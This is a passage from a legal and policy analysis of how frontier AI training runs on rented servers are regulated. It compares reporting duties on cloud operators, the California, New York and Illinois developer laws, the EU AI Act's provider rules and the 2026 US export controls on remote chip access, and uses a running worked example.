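Trade secrets are harder to protect. A competitor that knows the size and timing of a training run can estimate when to expect a new model, and some large operators develop models themselves. The September 2024 proposal would keep reports confidential under the Defense Production Act unless the President decides that withholding them would harm national defence. That would help keep a developer's information from being published, but it would do little to reassure a foreign company that distrusts the American government.

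Heim and colleagues acknowledge this distrust, and note that Chinese law requires companies to help the country's intelligence services when directed. They suggest that, among allies, an operator could report to the government of the customer's own country, which would share some of the information. In the example, the operator from D would report to A, which has a strong legal claim over the developer and may already know about the run, but may also want to protect a national champion.

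The likely cost depends on how many customers the rule covers. BIS estimated that the September 2024 proposal would apply to at most 15 companies at the time and take respondents a total of 5,000 hours a year. That is about 333 hours each for 15 companies, a minor expense for a firm that spends tens of millions of dollars on a single training run. The identity checks in the January proposal would affect many more customers, and most commenters on an earlier notice expected substantial costs.

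Some of those commenters also warned that foreign customers would move to non-American providers. Someone renting a few servers can switch easily, but a developer that needs 40,000 advanced chips has fewer alternatives. American companies run sites that account for at least 48% of the investment in Richardson and colleagues' sample of foreign projects. Still, the growth in Johor shows that companies other than the big American clouds can build at this scale, and developers who want to avoid being reported have the most reason to use them.

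Heim and colleagues therefore consider international coordination essential. They discuss a club of countries that restricts advanced chips to places with adequate oversight of operators. The club would make moving elsewhere much harder as long as its members controlled the supply of those chips, but it could reduce American chipmakers' sales and encourage excluded countries to develop their own chips.

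## The developer test: duties on whoever trains the model

The developer test places legal duties on the company that trains a model. Those duties are the same wherever the company rents servers and however many resellers stand between it and the machines, so it cannot avoid them by moving to a less watchful operator.

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that place duties on whoever trains the largest models. The European Union also regulates developers, but its rules apply to the company that supplies a model in the EU, wherever the model was trained. The two approaches usually make the same company responsible, but the results can differ when one company trains a model for another or when nobody releases the model.

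### Three American state laws

California's governor signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on 29 September 2025 (Morrison Foerster, *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53*, 2025). The law applies to "frontier developers", defined as those who have "trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model" (DLA Piper, 2025). A frontier model is a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data) that took more than 10^26 operations to train. Frontier developers must report safety incidents, and those with yearly revenue above $500 million, including affiliated companies, have additional duties.

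New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, then signed amendments in March 2026 that bring it closer to California's law. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) describes a frontier developer under the Act as a person who has trained a frontier model. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write more detailed rules.

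Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the first state law to require independent audits of these developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The details below come from the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the version the governor signed.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
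|---|---|---|---|
| Who is a developer | Whoever trained a frontier model or initiated its training | Whoever has trained a frontier model | Whoever trains a frontier model or initiates its training |
| Training compute | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 operations |
| Who has extra duties | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Developers above a revenue line | Developers with revenue above $500 million |
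| Link to the state | None in the definitions | Model developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | For the filing duty, model developed, deployed or operated at least partly in Illinois |
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year, for developers with extra duties |

The word "initiated" affects when the law begins to apply. In the worked example, the run passes 10^26 operations on its 74th day. A developer that starts a run on that scale probably initiates the training of a frontier model on the first day, so it cannot wait until day 74 to find out whether the law applies.

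None of these definitions depends on where the servers are, but location can still matter through the required link to the state. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* describes the link to New York as a limit on the whole law. The engrossed Illinois text requires a link only for the duty to file a disclosure statement, not for the duties on safety plans, audits and incidents. Engineers in Chicago who trained a model on servers in B and C would probably be developing it partly in Illinois. A company from A with no staff in Illinois could meet the condition by offering the model to customers there.

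A link of this kind has a legal advantage. American courts can strike down a state law that regulates business wholly outside the state, and MultiState suggests in *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* that New York's narrower scope may help its law survive such a challenge. The narrower scope may also exclude few developers. In *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), Davis Wright Tremaine expects developers of advanced models to deploy them nationwide, which would make the three laws a national standard in practice.

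The laws are less useful to a regulator who wants to know about particular training runs. The Illinois bill requires a disclosure statement with the developer's names, addresses, contacts and owners. A private company must list everyone who owns 5% or more, a much lower threshold than the 25% in the federal government's January 2024 proposal on cloud customers. Although training compute determines which developers have duties, the bill does not require the statement to include it or the location of the servers. The state agency that receives the statement may ask for more information.

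Most of the other duties concern risk. From 2028, a large developer in Illinois must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. Any frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a new model, and must tell the authorities about a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred.

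### Supplying a model in the European Union

The EU's AI Act places its duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act's definition of a provider as whoever develops such a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time, whether paid or free. The Act applies to providers inside and outside the EU.

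If the developer in the worked example offers its model to European customers, it is a provider even though it is from A and trained the model in B and C. Renting out the chips does not by itself make the companies from D and E providers. The Act uses "operator" as a collective term for providers, importers, distributors and others in the supply chain, not for the company that runs the servers.

The provider's duties depend on two compute figures. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives 10^23 FLOP as a rough guide to whether a model that generates language, images or video counts as general-purpose. Above 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that a model has capabilities matching those of the most advanced models and therefore poses "systemic risk", meaning risk on a scale that could affect the whole EU market. The example run would pass 10^23 FLOP in under two hours and 10^25 on its eighth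 day, and would finish at about 16 times the higher figure.

Every provider must keep technical documentation that includes the computing resources and energy used, and give it to the Commission on request. Some open-source models are exempt, but not those with systemic risk. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from attack. The duty to protect infrastructure could affect an operator indirectly, because a provider that trains on rented servers would need the operator's help to protect them.

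A provider established outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before placing its model on the market there. The representative is a person or company that accepts a written mandate to carry out the provider's obligations. This gives regulators someone to contact even if the provider has no European office.

The duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Providers with models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. An implementing regulation sets out how the Commission can demand access to a model, bring in independent experts to evaluate it, and conduct proceedings that may lead to a fine.

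### When the two-week notice is due

A provider must notify the Commission no later than two weeks after its model reaches the 10^25 threshold or it becomes known that the model will reach it, as the European Commission's *Article 52* page summarises. If the two weeks began only when the example run crossed the threshold on day eight, the notice would be due around day 22.

The deadline should come earlier, though, because the developer knows its plans. A developer that has booked 40,000 H100s for 120 days can calculate that the run will far exceed 10^25. If it settled this plan a month before training, the notice would be due about two weeks before training began. The provider can argue in the notice that its model does not pose systemic risk despite the compute, and the Commission then accepts or rejects the argument.

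Article 2(8) of the Act makes early notice less certain because it excludes research, testing and development activity that takes place before a model is on the market. A developer could argue that it therefore has no duties during training. But the notice rule expressly covers a threshold that a model *will* meet, and that wording would have much less effect if no duty could arise before release.

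The Commission tells providers to notify it when they are developing a model with systemic risk, which suggests that notice is due early. But it also describes the duty as covering models "to be placed on the EU market". A developer that had not decided whether to launch in Europe might wait until it had, which could be after training ended. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that the Commission's AI Office had been expected to clarify the duties that apply during development, but that the final guidelines offer no significant explanation.

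### Commissioned, joint and modified models

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) address several cases in which it is unclear who the provider is. They are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the AI Act, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

If a retailer pays a laboratory to train a model and then sells access to it under the retailer's own brand, the retailer is the provider under the AI Act because it had the model developed and put it on the market. The laboratory is not a provider unless it also markets the model. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* covers both this case and that of a developer that uploads its model to another company's online repository. The upload does not make the repository the provider.

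Illinois law might cover both companies, because the laboratory trains the model and the retailer arguably initiates the training. If the retailer has revenue above $500 million and the laboratory does not, the heavier duties apply only if the retailer counts as a developer. EU law is clearer, but it places the duty on the retailer, which may not know how much compute the laboratory used and would have to secure the right to that information in its contract.

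When a consortium has a model developed, the EU guidelines usually treat its coordinator as the provider, though the consortium itself may sometimes be the provider. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* discusses this approach. A coordinator that did not run the servers would need records from each member to state the total training compute.

The Illinois bill defines a "person" to include joint ventures and groups acting in concert. If five companies each contributed a fifth of the example run, each would have supplied about 3.3 × 10^25 operations, but they would still meet the compute threshold because the group as a whole trained the model. The revenue threshold is easier to avoid because it combines the revenue only of companies linked by control. A new joint venture with little revenue, in which no member has control, might therefore escape the heavier duties even if every member was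 large. The state could reply that the members are the group that trained the model, but the bill has no rule for adding up their revenue.

Under the EU guidelines, a company that modifies an existing model becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the model in the example, that is about 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP, or 40 days of training on the same 40,000 chips at the same utilisation. The new provider has to document only its own changes and the data it used.

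The Future of Life Institute also lists fixed thresholds of a third of 10^23 FLOP for general-purpose models and a third of 10^25 FLOP for those with systemic risk. These are useful when the later company cannot find out how much compute was used to train the original model. But the same chips would reach the higher threshold in about two and a half days, so a company's duties could depend heavily on what the original developer had told it.

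The relative threshold also lets changes accumulate. If two companies in succession each added 30% of the original compute, the model would have had 60% more training compute than the original, yet neither company would have crossed the threshold. The Illinois bill counts the original run together with any later fine-tuning that the developer applies to an earlier model. Read literally, this could make a company that lightly adjusts a very large model a frontier developer. The bill does not clearly settle whether such a company has "trained" the model, and a court might well hesitate to treat a few hours of fine-tuning as equivalent to the original run.

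### Models that nobody releases

A developer may train a model only to help its own staff with work such as writing code or designing the next model. A law that applies when a model is put on the market then covers little of this activity, even though a model can be stolen or misused before anyone sells it.

The Commission partly closes this gap by treating internal use as placing a model on the market when that use is essential for providing a product or service to others, or when it affects the rights of people in the Union. A company in A that used an unreleased model to screen job applicants in France would therefore have to comply. A model used only by researchers in A would probably fall outside the rule.

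Even the French case could end up in court. The Act defines making a model available as supplying it for distribution or use on the Union market in the course of commercial activity. A developer that keeps its model to itself could argue that it supplies nothing. It might also rely on the Act's exemption for models developed and used solely for scientific research, though a company that used its model to improve a commercial product would have trouble proving that research was the model's sole purpose.

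Laws based on training avoid the argument about supply. In Illinois, a developer can be a frontier developer without selling a model. From 2028, large developers' published frameworks must cover risks from internal use and the protection of unreleased weights. These developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. They must report critical safety incidents whether or not the model is on sale.

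This gives Illinois some information about unreleased models that the EU might never receive. The information still concerns risk rather than the training run itself, and Illinois would struggle to enforce the requirement against a company with no connection to the state. For the developer in the example, the most natural solution is for A, its home state, to pass a law covering training by its own companies anywhere in the world. Nationality is a secure legal basis for such a law, and Executive Order 14110 used it to require reports from American developers, but this approach works only if A's government wants the information.

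### One company with the whole record

The best argument for the developer test is that the developer knows far more about the run than anyone else. Its engineers launched the jobs in both B and C, so it has records of both halves even if it rented the machines from different operators. It does not have to match a reseller's customer records to an operator's machine logs. It also knows about earlier trials, later refinement, the data and the purpose of the model.

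It can also report in advance, because it has a schedule and a budget for the run.

But the developer also has the most reason to underreport its compute. It could put the example run just below the American threshold by claiming 24% utilisation instead of 40%, and nothing in the rental contract would disprove the claim. It could not plausibly get under the EU's threshold this way, because it would have to claim utilisation below about 2.4%. A low threshold covers more companies, but it makes it much harder for developers of the largest runs to avoid the rules by reporting a false figure.

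Illinois addresses dishonest reporting in three main ways. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It protects employees who work on serious safety risks when they report violations, which MultiState says New York dropped from its final law. From 2028, it also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor each year. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer and must have access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents.

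The audit checks whether the developer has complied with the rules on safety frameworks, transparency and risk. It does not explicitly require the auditor to check the compute of every run. More importantly, the audit requirement applies only to companies that already count as large frontier developers. If a company falsely claims to have stayed below 10^26 operations, this law gives it no auditor who could check the claim. In the EU, the Commission can demand documentation from a provider and evaluate the model, but it may overlook a developer that has never notified it.

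An outside record, such as the operator's billing data and chip readings, is therefore still necessary. Whistleblowers can reveal a run that the developer left out altogether, but a law in Illinois would give an engineer in A little practical protection if A's employment law allowed the company to dismiss her.

The penalties may also be too small to deter a dishonest company. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* puts the maximum at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Under the engrossed text, failing to file the disclosure statement costs $1,000 a day, or $120,000 over the length of the example run. These sums are small compared with the cost of the run, which takes about 115 million chip-hours and would cost $115 million even at a rental price of $1 per chip-hour. Bad publicity may matter more, since the large developers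 these laws target sell to businesses and governments that care about compliance.

### Developers beyond the regulator's reach

A fine is even less effective if the developer has no presence in the country that imposes it. The company from A may have no office, bank account or staff in Europe, and may ignore letters from EU regulators. An authorised representative helps with communication, but it may be a small firm with few assets of its own.

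The usual reply is that a developer with customers in a market has business to lose there. In some cases, the EU can also pursue a second company. Suppose the developer supplies its model only outside Europe, and another company builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU. According to the Future of Life Institute, under the guidelines, the model then counts as having entered the market. The original developer is the provider unless it explicitly excluded use in the EU, in which case the company selling the product is the provider.

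That company may be much easier to reach, but it is a poor source of information about the training run because it had no part in it. It can refuse to use the model unless the developer supplies the documentation, which works if the developer wants the business. Refusing is less effective when the developer has published the weights for anyone to download, because the European company can build its product without dealing with the developer.

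If the developer in the example never sells, shares or uses its model in Europe or the United States, the EU's market rules and the US states' laws, which depend on a link to local activity, give those governments little basis to act. Any action would have to come from A, the developer's home state, or from B, C and D through their links to the servers and the operator.

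## The headquarters test: United States controls on remote access

The United States can also reach such a developer through the chips it uses. American companies design most advanced AI chips, and American export law can attach conditions to a chip's use long after it has left the country. Since 19 November 2026, some of those conditions have depended on who uses the chips over a network. A data centre outside the United States may now need an American licence before it gives a company from China, Macau or 21 other countries access to a large amount of computing power. A company counts as from one of these places if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered there.

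This requirement applies regardless of where the foreign data centre is or who operates it. A separate rule covers shipments of chips to five countries, and depends on both the destination and where the recipient is headquartered. Both rules concern licences for chips and for access to them, and neither requires anyone to report a training run.

### From following the chip to following its user

The Export Administration Regulations cover exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfers, which are changes of end use or end user within the same foreign country. Each involves an item, meaning a commodity, software or technology. Renting out a server does not obviously fit any of these categories, because the server stays in place and the customer only sends jobs to it.

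In a 2009 advisory opinion, BIS reasoned that a company providing computing capacity does not ship or transmit any item to the user, so the regulations do not cover the service. Cloud companies and their lawyers relied on this opinion for years, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) still calls it widely cited.

In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) made the licensing rules for chips depend partly on where the buyer is headquartered. Since 17 November 2023, suppliers have needed a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world "for an entity" that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or Country Group D:5. That group, the American list of countries under an arms embargo, includes China. A supplier therefore needed a licence to sell H100s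 to a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary, even for a data centre in Malaysia.

An article in the National Law Review (2026) notes that the 2023 rule did not expressly mention renting. The article also describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of American AI chips as BIS tightened its controls on China. Many of those chips supplied computing power to Chinese customers remotely, and others were probably diverted to China.

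The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, on terms that depended on the destination country's tier. It also added a control on the weights of some advanced models. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule.

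In the same month, BIS issued guidance on training models for Chinese companies. A chip supplier might need a licence if it knew that a foreign data centre would use its chips to train a model for a company headquartered in China, and that the model would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The guidance came closer to basing controls on who uses the chips, but it depended on the model's purpose, which a supplier rarely knows.

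The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how the bureau reviews applications to export certain chips to China and Macau. From January 2026, applicants had to show know-your-customer procedures that would prevent unauthorised remote access to the chips. The condition applied only to new licences, so it did not affect data centres in Malaysia or Thailand that already had their chips and rented them to Chinese customers.

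By May 2026, many companies were unsure whether the headquarters rule of 2023 still applied. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau* (2026) traces the confusion to the announcement of May 2025. On 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that suppliers still needed a licence to export advanced chips to companies covered by the rule, wherever those companies were located.

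In November, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule on renting, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). As an interim final rule, it took effect immediately, although BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. It also formally abolished most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the validated-end-user programme for data centres. BIS states in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. WilmerHale takes this unusual statement as a sign that government departments disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

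### The 12,000,000 TPP threshold

A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a foreign data centre if it knows that the data centre gives or will give covered companies access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or Country Group D:5.

TPP, or total processing performance, combines a chip's peak speed with the length of the numbers it works on. For an H100 working on 16-bit numbers:

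989.5 trillion operations per second × 16 bits = 15,832 TPP

Aggregate TPP is the sum over all the chips in a group. The National Law Review article calculates how many units of common hardware exceed the threshold:

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
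| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

A threshold of 758 H100s is low for frontier training. At 40% utilisation, that many chips would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. They would draw about 0.5 MW at their rated power, whereas BIS told exporters in May 2025 to look closely at data centres above 10 MW. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer receive 26,900,000 TPP (about 1,700 H100s) a year without a licence.

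The 40,000 H100s in the worked example come to about 633 million TPP, or 53 times the threshold, so the run is far above the limit if A is China. A much smaller cluster that a Chinese company uses only to answer users' questions is also far above it, because the threshold does not distinguish training from other work. Since TPP measures speed, the threshold also does not depend on how long the customer keeps the chips or how busy they are.

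### Linked data centres

The limit applies to a customer's access at one data centre or across "linked data centres", so operators cannot avoid it simply by dividing the chips among several buildings. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) describes linked data centres as facilities connected so that they can share resources, balance workloads and replicate data. A digital connection is enough to link them. If an operator gave a Chinese customer 500 H100s in B and 500 in C, each group would total about 7.9 million TPP, which is below the limit, but together they would exceed it if the sites were linked.

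Counting linked sites together works well against a developer that splits a single training run. In the worked example, the developer would need 53 sites with no more than 757 H100s each to keep every site below the threshold. Those sites would have to exchange data throughout the run to train one model, so they would probably count as linked.

Other cases are less clear, such as when two unrelated Chinese customers each rent 400 H100s from the same operator. Each has access to about 6.3 million TPP, or about 12.7 million together. WilmerHale describes BIS as counting the access of all covered companies, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks the rule does not clearly settle whether operators must add separate customers together. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the capacity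 that serves covered customers from the rest.

The linked sites may also belong to different operators. The definition depends on how the sites work together, so a developer that connected clusters rented from two companies might bring both clusters within it. But the companies might not know about each other's clusters, and a supplier needs a licence only if it has the required knowledge.

### Headquarters, parents and customers' customers

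The headquarters test is meant to stop a Chinese company from avoiding the controls by opening an office elsewhere. A subsidiary incorporated in Singapore, with Singaporean staff and a Singaporean bank account, is still covered if its ultimate parent is in Shenzhen. A company with its headquarters and ultimate parent in France is not covered merely because some of its engineers are Chinese.

Intermediaries don't change this, because the rule covers direct and indirect access provided "to or for" a covered company. In the worked example, the operator from D knows only the reseller from E. If A is China and the operator gives the reseller access to 40,000 H100s for the developer, the access is still for a Chinese company.

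BIS goes further in the preamble, the explanation published with the rule. As quoted in Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the preamble also counts access if a customer from an unrestricted country uses the chips to train a model for a Chinese company, takes part in training one, or provides models to a Chinese company. Without the first case, a Chinese company could avoid the rule by hiring a laboratory in Europe to rent the chips and do the training.

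The reference to providing models could cover much more ordinary business. A French developer might rent 5,000 H100s in Thailand to run a model for thousands of customers, including a Chinese retailer that accounts for 1% of the use. The retailer's share would be about 800,000 TPP, well below the threshold, but the whole cluster would total 79 million. The operator could not know whether to apply for a licence until BIS explained which figure to use.

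The location of a company's headquarters also doesn't always show who controls it, because a group can move its head office or sell a division to friendly investors. BIS therefore expects data centres to check whether people or companies in covered countries own or control a customer, directly or indirectly. The National Law Review article reports that this check is meant to stop companies from using restructurings and spin-offs to avoid the controls.

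The check is broader than the licence requirement. If a Chinese shareholder owns 20% of a company headquartered in Singapore, the data centre should find that out, but the shareholding alone does not make the company's ultimate parent Chinese. Holland & Knight think BIS may be extending the idea of an ultimate parent to cover control as well as ownership. Until BIS clarifies this, operators have an argument for keeping such customers, though cautious ones may turn them away.

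### What suppliers must know about their customers' customers

A licence requirement based on knowledge would have little effect if suppliers could avoid asking questions. American export law already treats awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge of it. The November rule also requires suppliers of chips or servers to obtain enough information about a foreign data centre's KYC checks, including its checks on ownership, and to be able to give that information to BIS.

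If the data centre refuses to provide the information or cannot do so, that is a red flag for the supplier. If the supplier goes ahead without resolving it, BIS will presume that the supplier knows about a prohibited use. In effect, the supplier has to resolve the red flag, obtain a licence or cancel the sale.

This puts data centres under pressure that a host government might find hard to apply. A Malaysian operator that cites client confidentiality agreements to withhold information may not get its next delivery of chips. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects operators to renegotiate contracts with their customers, and with those customers' customers, to obtain the information they need.

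The information passes from the end user to the data centre and then to the supplier, so a false declaration by the end user can leave the supplier with a complete file that has the wrong name in it. The presumption covers data centres that don't answer, but it is much less effective against a convincing false answer.

Moving chips through several foreign companies does not remove the duty. A foreign-made product can normally fall outside American export controls if its American content is small enough, but that exemption does not apply to a server containing covered American chips if a company knows, at any point in the chain, that the server is for a prohibited use. American law also covers many advanced chips made abroad with American technology.

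### When installed chips get a new user

A supplier may have followed the rules when it delivered H100s to a data centre with no Chinese customers. If the data centre later rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as an in-country transfer. The data centre needs a licence even though the chips have the same owner and have not moved.

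The duty can fall on the data centre's owner, its operator or another party that makes the transfer, whether or not that party took part in the original import. WilmerHale add that there is no exception for foreign data centres run by American companies. Unless a shipment already has a licence, the supplier must tell the recipient that a later change to a prohibited use will require permission, which makes it harder for the recipient to claim ignorance.

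In the worked example, suppose that A is China and the operator from D already has the 40,000 chips in B and C. The operator would need a licence before giving the developer access through the reseller. Unlike the operator test, this rule imposes a duty on the operator because of who its customer is. If the developer came from France, the operator could rent out the same chips under this rule without a licence.

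Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies before 19 November have a 90-day transition period. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, they must have a licence by 17 February 2027, and a pending application is not enough. BIS decides applications case by case. Data centres that continue without a licence will "face future export restrictions", but the rule does not specify which ones.

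The 90-day transition leaves little time to get a licence, but a large cluster can do a lot of computation in that period. If the 40,000 H100s were already working for a Chinese developer, they could perform about 1.2 × 10^26 operations during the transition at 40% utilisation, assuming the transition provision allows the service to continue in the meantime, which it appears to do.

The provision applies to data centres that supply a "significant volume" of computing power. BIS does not define this term, though WilmerHale thinks it probably means the same 12,000,000 TPP. The firm also points out that BIS does not say exactly which prohibition the licence would exempt an existing service from. It is therefore unclear what transfer an operator would be licensing if its data centre has received no new chips and its customers have not changed.

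### The older rule and the 50% test

In the November preamble, BIS maintains that the 2023 rule on chips "for an entity" with Chinese headquarters has always covered chips supplied on a Chinese company's behalf. These include chips the company bought, directly or indirectly, and chips in a data centre where it was the exclusive or primary remote user. BIS defines a primary user as one with more than 50% of the total computing power.

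The two rules therefore measure different things:

| Chinese company's use of a foreign data centre | Share of the data centre | Aggregate TPP | Older rule, as BIS reads it | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 of 1,000 H100s | 60% | 9.5 million | Applies | Does not apply |
| 5,000 of 100,000 H100s | 5% | 79 million | Does not apply | Applies |
| 20,000 of 25,000 H100s | 80% | 317 million | Applies | Applies |

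The older rule can cover a small site that a Chinese company dominates, while the newer one covers a small share of a very large site. The older rule requires a licence when someone exports, reexports or transfers the chips, so the supplier's knowledge at that time still matters. BIS advises companies to voluntarily disclose violations of the older rule.

### Recommendation systems and servers in the United States

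A data centre does not need a licence for computing power that it supplies exclusively for "commercial recommender systems". These systems, which online shops and social media companies use, for example, rank, filter or suggest products, services or content to users. A party relying on this exception must report the arrangement to BIS.

The exception could matter a great deal for a company like ByteDance, whose business depends on recommending videos. But the system must be designed and used exclusively for this purpose, so a cluster that recommends videos during the day and trains a language model at night does not qualify. BIS also excludes systems that generate new content.

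This is much harder to check than to write into a rule. Video recommendation models also need training, and an operator could not always tell a large one from another kind of model by its power use and network traffic. An operator takes a risk if it relies on a customer's promise when it files a report with BIS.

The rule does not restrict renting chips in the United States. As the National Law Review article explains, chips installed in an American data centre have not been exported, and an in-country transfer is by definition within a foreign country. Under this rule, a Chinese developer that needs a licence to use 758 H100s in Thailand could use 40,000 in Texas without one.

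This is an odd result for a rule meant to keep computing power from Chinese companies. The reason may be legal. BIS built the rule on its authority over exports and transfers, and remote use of a server in Texas involves neither if one accepts the 2009 advice. In practice, the American government has somewhat more power over servers at home, where it can use a search warrant or an order to the operator. But it first has to know about the customer, and the January 2024 proposal on identity checks never took effect.

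### A separate rule for five countries

The November rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips and servers to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within any of these countries. BIS chose the five because it sees an unacceptable risk of diversion there. The test is based on location, and the requirement applies whatever the recipient plans to do with the chips.

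A recipient is exempt if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. The supplier must then file a monthly report with BIS. According to a second article in the National Law Review (2026), the report includes the companies involved and their ultimate parents, the destination, any further end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date.

Under the exemption, a shipment to one of the five countries can go without a licence because of where the recipient is headquartered, but the rule on remote access can require a licence because of where the customer is headquartered. The table shows how the two combine if a supplier sends 20,000 H100s to an operator that will rent all of them to one developer, which is not working for anyone else.

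| Operator and developer | Site in Malaysia | Site in Germany | Site in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| American operator, French developer | No licence, but monthly report | No licence | No licence |
| Singaporean operator, French developer | Licence | No licence | No licence |
| American operator, Chinese developer | Licence | Licence | No licence |
| Singaporean operator, Chinese developer | Licence | Licence | No licence |

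American operators gain a clear commercial advantage in Malaysia over local and Singaporean ones. BIS can defend this because it has more power over American companies and can punish them more easily. The advantage could also push local operators towards partnerships with American firms, or their customers towards American clouds, which would make host states even more dependent on foreign operators.

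When BIS reviews an application, it considers American national security and foreign policy, the effectiveness of the host country's export controls, and how well that country works with BIS on enforcement. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the list after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

### Whether BIS has the authority

The legal dispute is mainly about whether a remote customer uses the chip or buys a service from someone who does. If a new remote customer changes the chip's end use or end user, BIS can treat the change as a transfer and require a licence, as it could if the data centre sold the customer the chip. If the customer only buys a service, there is no transfer.

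BIS presents its rule as a "logical extension of existing controls". A Chinese company already needed a licence to obtain advanced chips anywhere in the world, and renting the same chips from a neighbour would defeat the purpose of that requirement. The wording also supports BIS's position, because "for an entity" can naturally cover a chip that somebody buys to serve that entity.

The opposing argument starts from the 2009 advice, to which WilmerHale see the new rule as a significant exception. They also point to the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to let the government restrict foreign adversaries' access to technologies through cloud computing. BIS supported the bill, apparently because it believed it needed the extra authority, but Congress has not passed it.

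BIS's support for the bill suggests that it saw its existing power as open to doubt. It does not prove that BIS lacked the power, since an agency may want Congress to settle a doubtful point before someone sues. A company challenging the rule could still cite both that support and the 2009 advice against BIS in court.

The doubts are stronger for some parts of the rule than for others. When a supplier ships 1,000 chips to a data centre that it knows will serve a Chinese company, the shipment is an actual export or reexport, and regulating the end use of exports is established practice for BIS. BIS's position is weaker when a data centre has owned the chips for two years and merely accepts a new customer. If a court struck down the rule only as it applies to installed chips, suppliers would still have to investigate data centres before each new delivery.

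The claim about 2023 is separate, because a company could accept the new rule and still deny that it broke the old one. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about earlier projects "contestable". Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) similarly says that existing rules arguably did not prevent remote access through third countries.

The first National Law Review article overstates BIS's position by presenting it as a claim that renting to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023. BIS's reading covers purchasers and those who use more than half of a data centre, so it would not make every rental illegal, and the new threshold is not redundant. However, BIS said publicly in 2009 that computing services were outside its rules, and the 2023 text did not mention a 50% test. A company that relied on both has a good argument that it had no fair warning.

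Companies therefore face a difficult decision about voluntary disclosure, which may reduce a penalty but also gives BIS evidence of conduct they believe was lawful. The decision is hardest when a data centre was built for a single Chinese tenant, whose share was obviously above 50%.

Foreign governments may object on other grounds. In the worked example, the United States could regulate a rental between companies from D, E and China, on servers in B and C, where the only American party is the original chip designer. Its claim would depend largely on the chips' American origin and on a threat to its security. The European Community protested against a comparable claim in 1982.

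### What BIS learns about training

The rule will give the American government new information through licence applications, monthly reports on some shipments to the five countries, and reports from those who rely on the recommender exception. The government can also ask suppliers for the KYC information they have collected.

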